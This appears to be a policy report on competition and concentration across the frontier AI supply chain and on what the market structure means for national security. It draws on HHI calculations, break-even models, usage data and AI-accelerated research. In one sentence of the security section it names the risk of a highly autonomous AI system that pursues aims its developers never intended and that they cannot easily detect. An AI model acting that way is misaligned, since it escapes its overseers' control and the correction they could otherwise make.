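# Market structure in frontier AI and its consequences for national security

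## The AI supply chain, measures of concentration and the security interests at stake

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies develop most of them, so those companies' costs, prices and rivals affect who gets the strongest systems, how soon and on what terms. Nuclear energy developed differently. European academics supplied the first ideas, the US government used them to build weapons through the Manhattan Project, and private firms entered about a decade later, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the way to civilian power plants. By contrast, *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease 2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observes that companies are leading the work on AI while still discovering what the technology can do and what harm it can cause.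 The paper criticizes security specialists for following the technical milestones closely but the business models hardly at all.

### From minerals to applications

An AI model sits near the end of a long supply chain. Firms closer to the raw inputs are upstream, and firms closer to the final user are downstream. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, follows the physical inputs down to the mine, while Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, sort organisations by the role they play. Put together with the CNAS account, their lists look like this:

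| Layer | What it supplies | Main firms or countries |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Gallium, silicon, rare earths, graphite and cobalt for chips and power equipment | China, above all at the refining stage |
| Chip-making machines | Extreme-ultraviolet scanners, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Chip design | Processors for training and running models | NVIDIA, then AMD, Google and Amazon; Huawei in China |
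| Memory | Fast memory stacked beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Fabrication and packaging | Finished chips, with logic and memory joined | TSMC (Taiwan); Intel, Rapidus and SMIC hope to catch up |
| Data centres and cloud | Computing for rent | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; newer firms such as CoreWeave; Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei in China |
| Training data | Text, labels and expert answers | Scale AI, Mercor |
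| Models | General-purpose systems that other firms build on | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; behind them Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| Applications | Products for the final user | The developers' own ChatGPT and Claude, older software companies, specialists in fields such as law |

Electricity is also part of the chain, but supply is limited more by delays in connecting to the grid than by a shortage of sellers. A new American generator typically waits about five years for a connection. Akimitsu measures concentration (the degree to which a few firms or countries hold most of a market) and finds that it is lowest for models and cloud services and rises steeply towards the machines and minerals.

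The term "supply chain" simplifies what is really a network. Cen and colleagues mapped about 9,700 organisations by running automated searches for public documents and using a language model to extract the relationships described in them. Many organisations occupy several positions at once, and some links are circular, as when one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. The map is densest around the 36 model developers from which the search began, and it omits private deals. Still, it supports a point obscured by a list of layers, that a company's power over others comes from their dependence on it for something scarce. This dependence can extend through several intermediaries to users who have never heard of the supplier.

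Google is vertically integrated, meaning that it operates at several layers of the supply chain. It designs chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models and owns search and email products that can deliver them to users. Such a company may have reason to treat outsiders worse than its own divisions. Gertz and Kilcrease give the example of a cloud provider that charges its in-house model team much less for computing than it charges a rival developer. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, warns that established technology companies can effectively pick the winners among younger AI firms because they control the computing, the data and the channels through which products reach customers.

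### What the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures

Competition authorities usually put a number on concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). One takes each firm's share of the market in percent, squares it, and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market of four equal firms has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4 × 25² = 2,500. Three firms with shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent give 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400, and the leader accounts for about nine-tenths of that total because squaring weights large shares heavily. A single seller gives the maximum, 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which is about 1.85 for the 70-20-10 market.

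US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index exceeds 1,800. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* illustrates this threshold, which a market of five equal firms exceeds (2,000) and a market of six does not (1,667). A merger is presumed illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, though the companies may rebut that presumption with evidence. When two firms with shares of a and b percent merge, the index rises by 2ab, so a merger of the two smaller firms in the earlier example would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points and bring the market to 5,800.

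They get that chance because a high index does not prove market power, meaning a firm's ability to hold its price above the competitive level without losing its customers. One reason economists give, according to Akimitsu's review, is that a firm may have won its share by being better or cheaper, in which case the rising index is a result of competition. The cause of the rise therefore matters, and only a study of the particular market can establish it. Economists once inferred market power directly from market structure but have largely stopped doing so. The issue is still politically disputed. After the chair of the Federal Trade Commission kept the current merger guidelines in force in February 2025, *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, attacked them as a return to judging mergers by market share instead of consumer welfare.

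The other difficulty is where to draw the market's boundary. Studies that Akimitsu cites found that concentration in the United States rose between 1990 and 2014 when measured nationally but fell when measured locally. For frontier models, measured concentration depends heavily on the boundary. Akimitsu's figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models, and is well below 1,800. Gertz and Kilcrease look only at the most capable systems and see three leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three equal firms would score 3,333. Both descriptions can be right, for different buyers. A business that wants cheap summaries of its mail can choose among a dozen developers, but a military cyber unit that needs the best model has far fewer options. The market also looks concentrated when developers are grouped by nationality, because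 nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

Security planners also need to assess supplier dependence, a buyer's exposure to a supplier that it cannot replace quickly. Market shares do not measure this. A ministry may have only one approved supplier in a market of ten and need a year to approve another, or ten model developers may all rely on the same chip factory. Dependence can therefore be severe even where the concentration index is low. It can also be mild in a highly concentrated market, for example if the dominant seller's product has a close substitute in a neighbouring market.

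### Security for whom

Gertz and Kilcrease list three national security interests of the United States. The first is to gain the benefits of powerful AI while limiting its misuse for cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, disinformation, or aid to hostile armed forces. Developers build safeguards into their models, but these are imperfect and left to each company's discretion. Skilled users can also remove them from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The second interest is to keep AI systems reliable and controllable. Failures range from a misread instruction to a highly autonomous system that pursues aims its developers never intended and cannot easily detect. The third is to keep a geopolitical lead, above all over China, in developing AI and supplying it to the rest of the world. A rival with a large share of the world market could use other countries'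 dependence on its products as leverage.

These interests conflict. A government worried about its lead may tolerate rushed testing, but if it halts development until every safety problem is solved, it may lose the lead to a state that did not halt. Broad adoption serves the first interest but also increases the number of people who could misuse the technology.

An allied state could adopt the first two interests almost unchanged. It would have to rewrite the third, because an American lead protects an ally only while Washington and a handful of American companies keep supplying it on acceptable terms. Gertz and Kilcrease found that this worry drives much of the foreign demand for sovereign AI, a state's effort to control the computing, models or data on which its AI use depends. Another motive is the wish to earn more from the technology at home. Most such efforts stop well short of independence,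 and some protect only sensitive data while running on foreign chips and models. An ally would probably also want to avoid falling behind. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report written for governments in general, lists economic and military decline through slow adoption among the main risks, along with attacks by rogue actors. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) calls for a European preparedness plan, with a report to the European Council within about six months if possible.

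A non-aligned state without frontier developers has less reason to care which great power leads. Its third interest might be to have several suppliers from rival countries, none of which can cut it off alone. Cheap Chinese models, which are on the American list of dangers, would then be a form of insurance. For China, the American lead is itself the threat, and US limits on chip exports give Chinese companies a strong reason to look for methods that need fewer of the best chips. Albert Hirschman, one of the two economists for whom the index is named, described the general mechanism in 1945. When trade leaves one state much more dependent than the other, the less dependent state can turn the difference into political power.

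Governments disagree about what counts as misuse, including which kinds of surveillance or military targeting are legitimate. A government may also press a company to loosen its safeguards.

### One seller, a few, or many

Gertz and Kilcrease do not claim that any market structure is better or worse for American security. They rely on desk research and several dozen confidential interviews in the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington and the United Arab Emirates. This evidence is enough to produce hypotheses but not to confirm them, though the hypotheses are specific enough to be tested against events.

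If one company controls a whole layer of the supply chain, access becomes easier to police, so terrorists and hostile armies should find it harder to obtain dangerous models or large amounts of computing. Without close competitors, the company can also let safety research keep pace with capability. Gertz and Kilcrease cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its Mythos model only to approved users for defensive security work. The example is imperfect because Anthropic had strong rivals at the time and only a temporary lead. Gertz and Kilcrease also warn of a company that is too big to fail. Society would depend on it so heavily that the government could no longer regulate it as an ordinary business, and the company could push back against any rule it disliked. A fault in its product might have catastrophic effects. CSET similarly worries that a "digital monoculture", an industry with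 little variety, copes badly with economic disruption and technological surprise. If the monopoly hypothesis is right, fewer people should have access to dangerous systems, but governments should lose bargaining power as their alternatives disappear.

Gertz and Kilcrease think the most likely outcome is a few strong rivals, because the cost of competing keeps most newcomers out and no leader has yet shut out the others. In such a market, a government or large customer that a supplier mistreats can switch to another. Officials can also get a small group of companies to agree to voluntary commitments and codes of practice more easily than they can confront one dominant company or pursue many small ones. The danger is a race in which each company cuts back on testing for fear that a rival will release first. An agreement among the companies to stop cutting back might help, but a competition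 authority could see it as collusion. Much of this hypothesis depends on whether buyers can actually switch suppliers, and how fast, which is an empirical question that counting sellers doesn't answer.

With wide dispersal, useful AI is cheap and plentiful, and no company or state can use its control of the supply to dominate others. But governments lose control. Export controls fail when a foreign substitute is freely available, and firms in a crowded market may refuse to pay for safety measures that their competitors skip. According to reports that Gertz and Kilcrease cite, guardrails in leading models use 5 to 16 percent of the computing for inference (running the trained model). That expense would matter a lot to a supplier that competes on price, but might matter little to one with a clearly better product. Dispersal may also slow progress at the frontier. If followers can quickly copy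 a new model for a fraction of its cost, for instance by distillation (training their own model on its outputs), the leaders have less reason to spend huge sums on the next one. Whether slower progress would harm American security depends on which of the three interests is considered.

Gertz and Kilcrease infer a "complex, non-linear relationship" between concentration and national security from the danger of excessive corporate power, the difficulty of controlling access in a dispersed market, and the scale a company needs to stay competitive. Their reasoning suggests that the effect of losing a developer depends on how many remain, whereas in a linear relationship each loss would help or harm security by the same amount, and policy could simply push in one direction. Going from fifty capable developers to four might make misuse much easier to prevent while reducing choice only a little,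 but going from four to one would eliminate choice. They do not claim that security peaks at some intermediate level of concentration, and there may be no single curve that describes the relationship. As the market moves towards monopoly, control over misuse could steadily improve while a government's leverage over its suppliers steadily declines. The net effect on security would then depend on the weight given to each, which makes the claim of a non-linear relationship hard to refute unless one tracks the interests separately.

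*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the American research organisation RAND, also treats the degree of centralisation as crucial and examines how it affects which states gain or lose power. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Its eight scenarios combine two degrees of centralisation with four geopolitical outcomes. If several actors are in a tight race, the outcome may favour the United States and its allies ("Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads"), favour its adversaries ("Cold War 2"), weaken both ("The Wild Frontier") or end in a halt to development ("The Corked Bottle"). If one actor leads, the corresponding scenarios are "The New '90s", "Authoritarian Advantage", "The AGI Coup" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing",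 in which war stops development. Pavel and colleagues tested and revised the scenarios in 26 interviews. They chose them for the size of their impact and do not claim that they are likely.

Every geopolitical outcome in this scheme appears at both degrees of centralisation, so who gains depends on both the number of actors and which of them leads. The scheme is coarser than the CNAS one because its "multiple actors" category covers both a handful of rivals and many dispersed developers, for which Gertz and Kilcrease expect quite different outcomes. Pavel and colleagues also warn that centralisation and geopolitics affect each other. Cheaper training methods would let more actors in and make it harder for any one state to dominate. Export controls on chips, which governments adopt for security reasons, could leave fewer actors developing AI.

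## The market for frontier models: how many developers can it support?

The cost of staying at the frontier has risen steeply, which limits how many developers can compete. A company must pay for researchers, data and an enormous amount of computing before it has a model to sell. This cost is fixed, meaning it stays the same however many questions the model answers. The marginal cost, which is the cost of each additional answer, is low because it covers only some chip time and electricity.

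Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, break the spending down further. The biggest item is pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of text. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to pre-train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a field such as medicine or law, adds a smaller fixed cost for each field. Running the model adds costs that grow with use. In November 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens of output from GPT-4o (a token is a fragment of text, roughly a syllable), and Korinek and Vipra took this to be close to OpenAI's cost of producing it.

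Korinek and Vipra cite another estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had grown about threefold a year for fifteen years, or about tenfold every two years. This spending can't outgrow the economy forever, but they expected it to increase for several more years.

The seller also has little time to recover what it spends on a model. A railway can charge for the same track for decades, whereas OpenAI released seven updates of GPT-4 in under twenty months. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the most-used model on one large marketplace typically held first place for only a few months. The chips, the data and the engineers' experience outlast the model, but the trained model itself loses most of its commercial value once a better one appears at a similar price.

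### A break-even calculation

Let F be the fixed cost that each developer must recover during a model's commercial life, Q the total demand in that time, and m the margin, meaning the price of a unit minus its marginal cost. If N equally good developers share the market evenly, each sells Q/N units and has mQ/N left to set against its fixed cost. Nobody loses money as long as mQ/N is at least F, which rearranges to

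N ≤ mQ/F

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula. With a margin of $2 per million tokens and demand of 6 quadrillion tokens, the developers together have $12 billion to cover their fixed costs.

| Fixed cost per developer | Margin per million tokens | Demand (quadrillion tokens) | Total margin | Developers that can break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $2 | 6 | $12 billion | 4 |
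| $9 billion | $2 | 6 | $12 billion | 1 |
| $9 billion | $2 | 18 | $36 billion | 4 |
| $9 billion | $1 | 18 | $18 billion | 2 |

If the fixed cost triples and nothing else changes, the market can support only one developer instead of four. That developer makes a profit of $3 billion, but no rival has a reason to enter, because two developers would each have $6 billion to cover costs of $9 billion. If demand also triples, the market can support four again. Rising costs therefore reduce the number of developers only if they grow faster than demand. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought that either could grow faster.

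The last row shows a weakness of the formula, which treats the margin as fixed. In practice, more competitors usually mean lower prices, so a market that looks big enough for four developers may support only two once they start undercutting each other. A shorter commercial life has the same effect as lower demand. If a better model appears after six months instead of twelve, each developer has half as many sales to recover the same outlay. The formula also assumes that developers are alike, but a company that trains a slightly older kind of model at a fraction of the cost can break even with far fewer customers.

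Borders can also reduce the number of developers, because they divide Q. Suppose that governments reserve 6 of the 18 quadrillion tokens for the developers of one bloc and 12 for those of another. At a fixed cost of $9 billion, the smaller bloc can support one developer and the larger bloc two, for a total of three, compared with four in an undivided market. Restrictions on a rival's models, such as those Gertz and Kilcrease recommend for Chinese products where the risk justifies them, help divide the market in this way. China therefore has a reason to sell abroad. Independence would also be costly for an allied state. A country that wanted its own frontier developer would need customers for 4.5 quadrillion tokens in this example, or taxpayers willing to cover the shortfall.

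### Is it a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the formal condition. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then for any split of Q into Q₁ and Q₂,

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

They illustrate it with a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste, and few people would build one, because two owners selling identical balls would drive the price down to the marginal cost and neither would recover what it spent on its factory.

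The condition always holds for developers with a fixed cost F and a constant marginal cost c. To produce a quantity Q, one firm spends F + cQ and two firms spend 2F + cQ, so the single firm is cheaper by F. By this narrow test, even the market in the first row of the table, where four developers break even, is a natural monopoly, because the four spend $12 billion on fixed costs and one would have spent $3 billion. The test detects duplicated spending, but it does not show how many firms will survive. That depends largely on whether their products are alike enough to force prices down, as in the ping-pong example.

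*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 RAND report, includes a homogeneous product in its definition of a natural monopoly. Its other criteria are economies of scale, sunk costs (money a company cannot recover if it leaves the market), economies of scope and network effects. Economies of scope are savings from using one asset for several products. A network effect exists when each new user makes the product more valuable to the others, as on a social network. The report treats data, research and the computing used for training as fixed costs, and the cost of running models as a less significant variable cost.

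Two years later the market meets some of these criteria better than others. The sunk costs have grown. Economies of scope remain very large, because one model can edit text, check code and plan a holiday, and its developer can spread a single training bill over all those uses. But running costs probably matter more than they did in 2024, because reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and customers pay for those steps. When a larger part of the total cost rises with use, a bigger company has less of an advantage. Network effects are weak, since one ChatGPT user gains little directly from another. The market is furthest from meeting the requirement of a homogeneous product. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in every kind of work, and that users favoured different models for different tasks even when the models had similar benchmark scores.

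Goldstein and Salib also object that the older studies, the RAND report and Korinek and Vipra's work, came before DeepSeek's success and the shift to reinforcement learning in early 2025. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. A company that trains models this way needs well-built practice environments more than a vast record of its users' conversations. Goldstein and Salib argue from the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, that a developer can match the best model cheaply if it is willing to arrive six months later, so the high cost of the frontier does not keep competitors out of the market as a whole.

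Their case is good for that wider market but much weaker for the frontier, where they count only three or perhaps four companies. Buyers that need the best model, such as a military cyber unit, may be unable to wait six months. Cheap followers may also reduce the number of frontier developers, because they take customers from the leaders and lower their margins without reducing what the leaders must spend. In the break-even formula, m and Q fall while F stays the same. Practice environments weaken the advantage of having many users, but they also add to the fixed cost because engineers have to build them before the first sale.

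Goldstein and Salib argue mainly against the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who want governments to act early, for example by regulating prices as they would for a utility or by financing a public competitor. Goldstein and Salib would have governments do nothing for now. Drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, they argue that some market power rewards innovation, much as a patent does. The formula partly supports this, since no developer can pay for a frontier model with a margin of zero. But it doesn't show how large the margin needs to be, and a defence ministry might reasonably accept higher prices in return for a third or fourth supplier.

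### Why the market might tip, and why it has not

A market tips when one firm's modest lead grows until it has nearly all the customers. Korinek and Vipra cite the digital platforms of the early 2000s as a precedent. Many companies entered, competed fiercely and lost money for years, each hoping to be the one that survived. Most dropped out when they could no longer sustain the losses, and the few that remained began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra say a market can tip because of economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback (users supply data, which improves the product, which attracts more users) and customers' tendency to stay with what they know.

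They expected network effects to matter much less for AI models than for platforms. They thought data feedback was real but not the main source of better models, and cited the economist Joshua Gans's result that a company with less data can catch up if each extra batch of data helps less than the one before. The remaining factors were scale, scope and inertia.

The market changed quickly between the two versions of Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. The first version, from 2023, observed that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. GPT-4 was then well ahead of every other model, and at the end of that year OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together took 69 percent of spending on generative AI, against 7 percent for Google. By the time the revised version appeared in November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original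 GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people vote on pairs of answers. OpenAI's best model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which suggested that a newcomer with enough money could still enter the market.

Developers could compete only if they had enough money. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra connect these exits with the rising cost of competing. The number of closed-model developers on OpenRouter, the marketplace that Demirer and colleagues studied, reached ten in April 2025 and had not grown by December. Nearly all the new entrants offered open-weight models.

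The large number of developers is also weaker evidence against tipping than it seems. In digital platform markets, many loss-making firms competed before the shake-out, funded by investors who each hoped to own the winner. If investors are funding today's AI developers for the same reason, there may be more developers than customer revenue could sustain. Prices, usage and profits are therefore better evidence of whether the market is tipping than the number of developers on a leaderboard.

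### What customers pay, and how easily they leave

Demirer and colleagues used daily usage figures from OpenRouter for 2025 and records of individual firms' use of Microsoft's Azure cloud service from July 2023 to June 2025. Neither source includes people who use ChatGPT directly. OpenRouter's customers tend to be young software companies, and programming makes up close to half of its recent use. Azure's closed models in those years were mainly OpenAI's. The findings are therefore a better guide to how business customers behave than to any developer's share of the world market. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft.

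The price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply. A model about as good as GPT-4 cost roughly a thousandth as much after two years. Yet the average price customers paid barely changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because they kept moving to better models. A developer can therefore keep charging about the same only if it keeps investing in better models, since competitors will soon sell the equivalent of its current ones for almost nothing.

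Companies with closed models rarely cut the price of a model once it was on sale, and often launched its successor at the same price, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. They competed mostly by offering more for the same money. In late 2024, by contrast, Korinek and Vipra thought competition was close to the textbook case in which rivals with identical products cut prices to marginal cost.

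Open-weight models cost almost 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Even so, their share of usage fell back from about 45 percent in August 2025 to 25 percent by December. Either the benchmarks miss something that buyers value or buyers distrust open models, perhaps over privacy or customer support. Either way, closed developers have some room to charge more than a near-substitute costs. Demirer and colleagues reported the thousandfold fall and the 90 percent discount again in a further version of the study, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026.

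Whether developers could increase their income by cutting prices depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at about 1.1 by comparing companies that ran the same open-weight model at different prices on the same day. That figure overstates the response of the whole market, because switching to a cheaper host is easier than finding new work for AI, and OpenRouter's software sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. At an elasticity of 1, a price cut leaves total spending roughly unchanged but raises the cost of serving customers, so in the short run a price war would shrink the sum available for fixed costs. Growth has to come from new uses and new users. There is plenty of room for it, since only 18 percent of American businesses reported using AI in the Census Bureau surveys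 that Gertz and Kilcrease cite.

Much of the demand is also for models below the frontier. In December 2025, nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored 0.6 or less on a composite benchmark, when the best model scored above 0.7. Programmers used the strongest models on average, while translators used much weaker ones. Gertz and Kilcrease describe a possible future in which "good enough" models offer about 80 percent of frontier performance for a tenth of the price and take most of the business. In the break-even formula, a frontier developer's Q should include only the customers who will pay for the best model. They may pay much more per token, which raises m, but if they are few, the market can support fewer frontier developers than total AI spending suggests.

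The lead in usage on OpenRouter changed hands repeatedly in 2025. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point, and Anthropic's share peaked at 50 percent. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60 percent of usage, and none of them had existed in February. Akimitsu's low concentration index for model usage, near 1,150, is equivalent to a market of almost nine equal firms.

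That figure overstates how much choice any particular buyer has. When Demirer and colleagues calculated the index separately for each kind of work, it was between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, about what two or three equal firms would produce. For translation it was nearly 8,000. Different companies lead in different fields, so combining the fields makes the market look less concentrated than it is within each one. A government that needs a model for one demanding purpose should look at the figure for that purpose.

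The evidence on switching bears most directly on security, because a few strong rivals protect a government from a difficult supplier only if it can switch to one of them. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent two years later. Most of those firms still sent over 90 percent of their work to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were experimenting with the others. New releases tended to take customers from the same company's older products. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini barely changed. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a huge share within a week, helped by free access in some coding tools, but use of its main rivals kept growing as before.

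Customers can move quickly but mostly don't move between companies. This inertia would entrench a dominant firm if there were one. With several established firms, it protects each from the others, which is one reason the market may settle at a handful of developers. Gertz and Kilcrease add that the obstacle may be the application rather than the model. A large company that has built its procedures around one product may find it hard to leave, even if the product's maker can easily replace the model inside it. A ministry could test whether it can switch by running its own work on a second supplier's model from time to time, since the existence of other suppliers does not prove that any of them could take over.

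### Can the developers make a profit?

By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) of $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the entire generative AI market in 2023. By these figures, revenue grew more than thirtyfold in about three years. If spending on computing for frontier models had kept tripling each year, it would also have grown about thirtyfold. This comparison is crude because it compares two companies' revenue with an estimate for a whole market and extends an old cost trend, but it suggests that demand has roughly kept pace with costs, as in the third row of the table. It also suggests that the rapid shrinkage to one developer shown in the second row has not happened.

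A developer's revenue must first cover the cost of running its models. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 brought in more than it cost to run. However, the surplus it earned before its successor arrived did not cover the earlier research and development, in large part because the successor came within months.

A loss in the company's annual accounts would have been weaker evidence, because a fast-growing developer can lose money every year even if its business is sound. For example, a developer might spend $3 billion on a model and earn a $5 billion margin from it the following year, while spending $9 billion on the next model. Its accounts for that year would show a $4 billion loss, although the first model had paid for itself. Epoch instead compared one model's income with the spending that led to it, and GPT-5 still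 fell short. That result covers only one model from one company, and revenue has grown greatly since.

If, for illustration, half of the $100 billion were left after running costs, two companies of equal size could each spend $25 billion a year on research, training and everything else before making a loss. If a frontier programme costs less than that, both can cover the cost from revenue and there may be room for other developers. If it costs more, they depend on investors, unless, like Google, they can pay for their models out of their other businesses. Some of Google's rivals rely on investment from cloud companies and chip makers.

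This dependence can affect security because a developer that needs new capital every year can fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of its models, such as a rise in interest rates or a change of mood among investors. A government that uses its products would then have to find a replacement while other customers were looking for one too. An allied government would also have to worry that the US government might rescue the company on terms that put American users first.

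### AI that speeds up AI research

None of the forces considered so far has produced a monopoly. The most plausible way for one to arise is through developers' use of AI in their own work, which Korinek and Vipra call the intelligence feedback loop. A company with better models than its rivals can use them to write code and run experiments, which brings its next model sooner, and that model speeds up the work again. They add that this works only if further progress does not become harder so quickly that it cancels the gain. Gertz and Kilcrease likewise expect that if a leading company achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly trains its own successors, a small lead could grow until its rivals were unable to compete.

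Faster research does not necessarily lengthen the leader's head start. Suppose that each company's research speed depends only on how good its own latest model is, and that all companies follow the same path. A company six months behind will reach the leader's present position in six months and then move as fast as the leader does today, so it stays six months behind. But if research has become six times as fast, those six months contain what used to be three years of progress, and customers may no longer treat the follower's model as a substitute. The delay itself grows only if the leader has a further advantage, such as more money for scarce chips or exclusive use of its best model as a research tool. This is why Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders early access to the leaders' most capable systems.

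Faster coding does not speed up research by the same factor either. If programming takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project becomes about 1.6 times as fast, because the other 60 percent, which includes waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, takes as long as before.

This may help to explain what Google DeepMind reported in October 2026. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article in Decrypt, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the laboratory had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

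A steady index does not quite prove that AI contributed nothing. If each gain is harder to achieve than the last, progress might have slowed without AI's help, and the index does not measure what would have happened without it. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview reported by The News International that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He was using the term for AI that helps to build its successors, a looser meaning than AI that improves itself without people. In that sense, his remark is compatible with the October figures. It may also reflect a change in the weeks between the report and the interview, but the October report was based on measurements, while his remark was a judgement given in an interview.

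OpenAI's figures show acceleration more clearly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), the company disclosed its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a newly trained model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of training runs, would have suggested a slowdown. OpenAI thinks it conceivable that AI will bring many rapid advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

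Something at OpenAI has changed, then, but the falling loss does not show what caused the change. AI-assisted research is one possible cause, but a new training method found by people would produce the same curve, and better data might too. The period of faster decline also covers less than a year. Customers do not pay for low loss itself, and it is uncertain how much a sevenfold change in its rate of decline improves the work that models produce.

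The larger gap in the evidence on monopoly is that each source covers only one company. OpenAI's record shows that a leading developer's progress has accelerated by one measure. It doesn't show that OpenAI is progressing faster than Anthropic or Google, which could be making similar gains with their own models. Google DeepMind's report gives some reason to doubt that every leader benefits equally, and this route to monopoly requires unequal benefits. Testing for them would require the same measure from several developers over the same months, along with the amount of computing each used.

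Market shares would be slow to show that one developer had pulled ahead. Gertz and Kilcrease note that companies can keep their strongest models for internal use. A developer with a research lead might do this while selling a weaker model in apparently normal competition with others, and the concentration index would stay low throughout. US officials would need disclosure from inside the companies to notice the lead, and other governments would need the US government or the companies to tell them.

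## Chips, chip-making machines and minerals with few suppliers

Developers that compete on marketplaces such as OpenRouter all depend, directly or through a cloud company, on suppliers with few or no rivals. In August 2026, Akimitsu calculated the HHI for each layer of the supply chain, using market data mostly from 2024 and 2025.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Models, by usage on OpenRouter | 19% (one developer) | about 1,150 |
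| Cloud services, by revenue | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

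Several of the high scores are each the square of one market share. Packaging scores 8,100 because TSMC's share is estimated at 90 percent, and the scores for cobalt, rare earths and graphite are the squares of China's shares. Akimitsu squares only the shares of companies or countries that a source names, so each index is a minimum. For packaging, this leaves out at most 100 points, the amount that one rival with the whole remaining 10 percent would add. An error in TSMC's share would matter more. The 90 percent is an estimate by TrendForce, a market research firm, and if the true share were 80 percent, the index would fall to 6,400.

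The gallium figures are more reliable because they come from the US Geological Survey. The cloud figure is among the least reliable because it covers ordinary web hosting and storage as well as AI computing. But better data probably wouldn't change the general order. Even if the frontier had only three developers of equal size, it would score 3,333, which is lower than the score for memory.

Gertz and Kilcrease see meaningful concentration in both models and infrastructure, which they define to include both chips and data centres. Akimitsu's figures are a reason to separate the two. A developer in a dispute with one cloud company can approach another, but a chip manufacturer has no alternative to ASML.

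### What the scarce inputs do

Nvidia designs the processors that most developers use, but it owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For the most advanced chips, that foundry is usually TSMC. Factories in Taiwan produce 92 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips, the kind that carry out calculations. Moving a design to another foundry can take more than a year, because engineers lay out each chip to suit one foundry's process and must redo that work and test the result.

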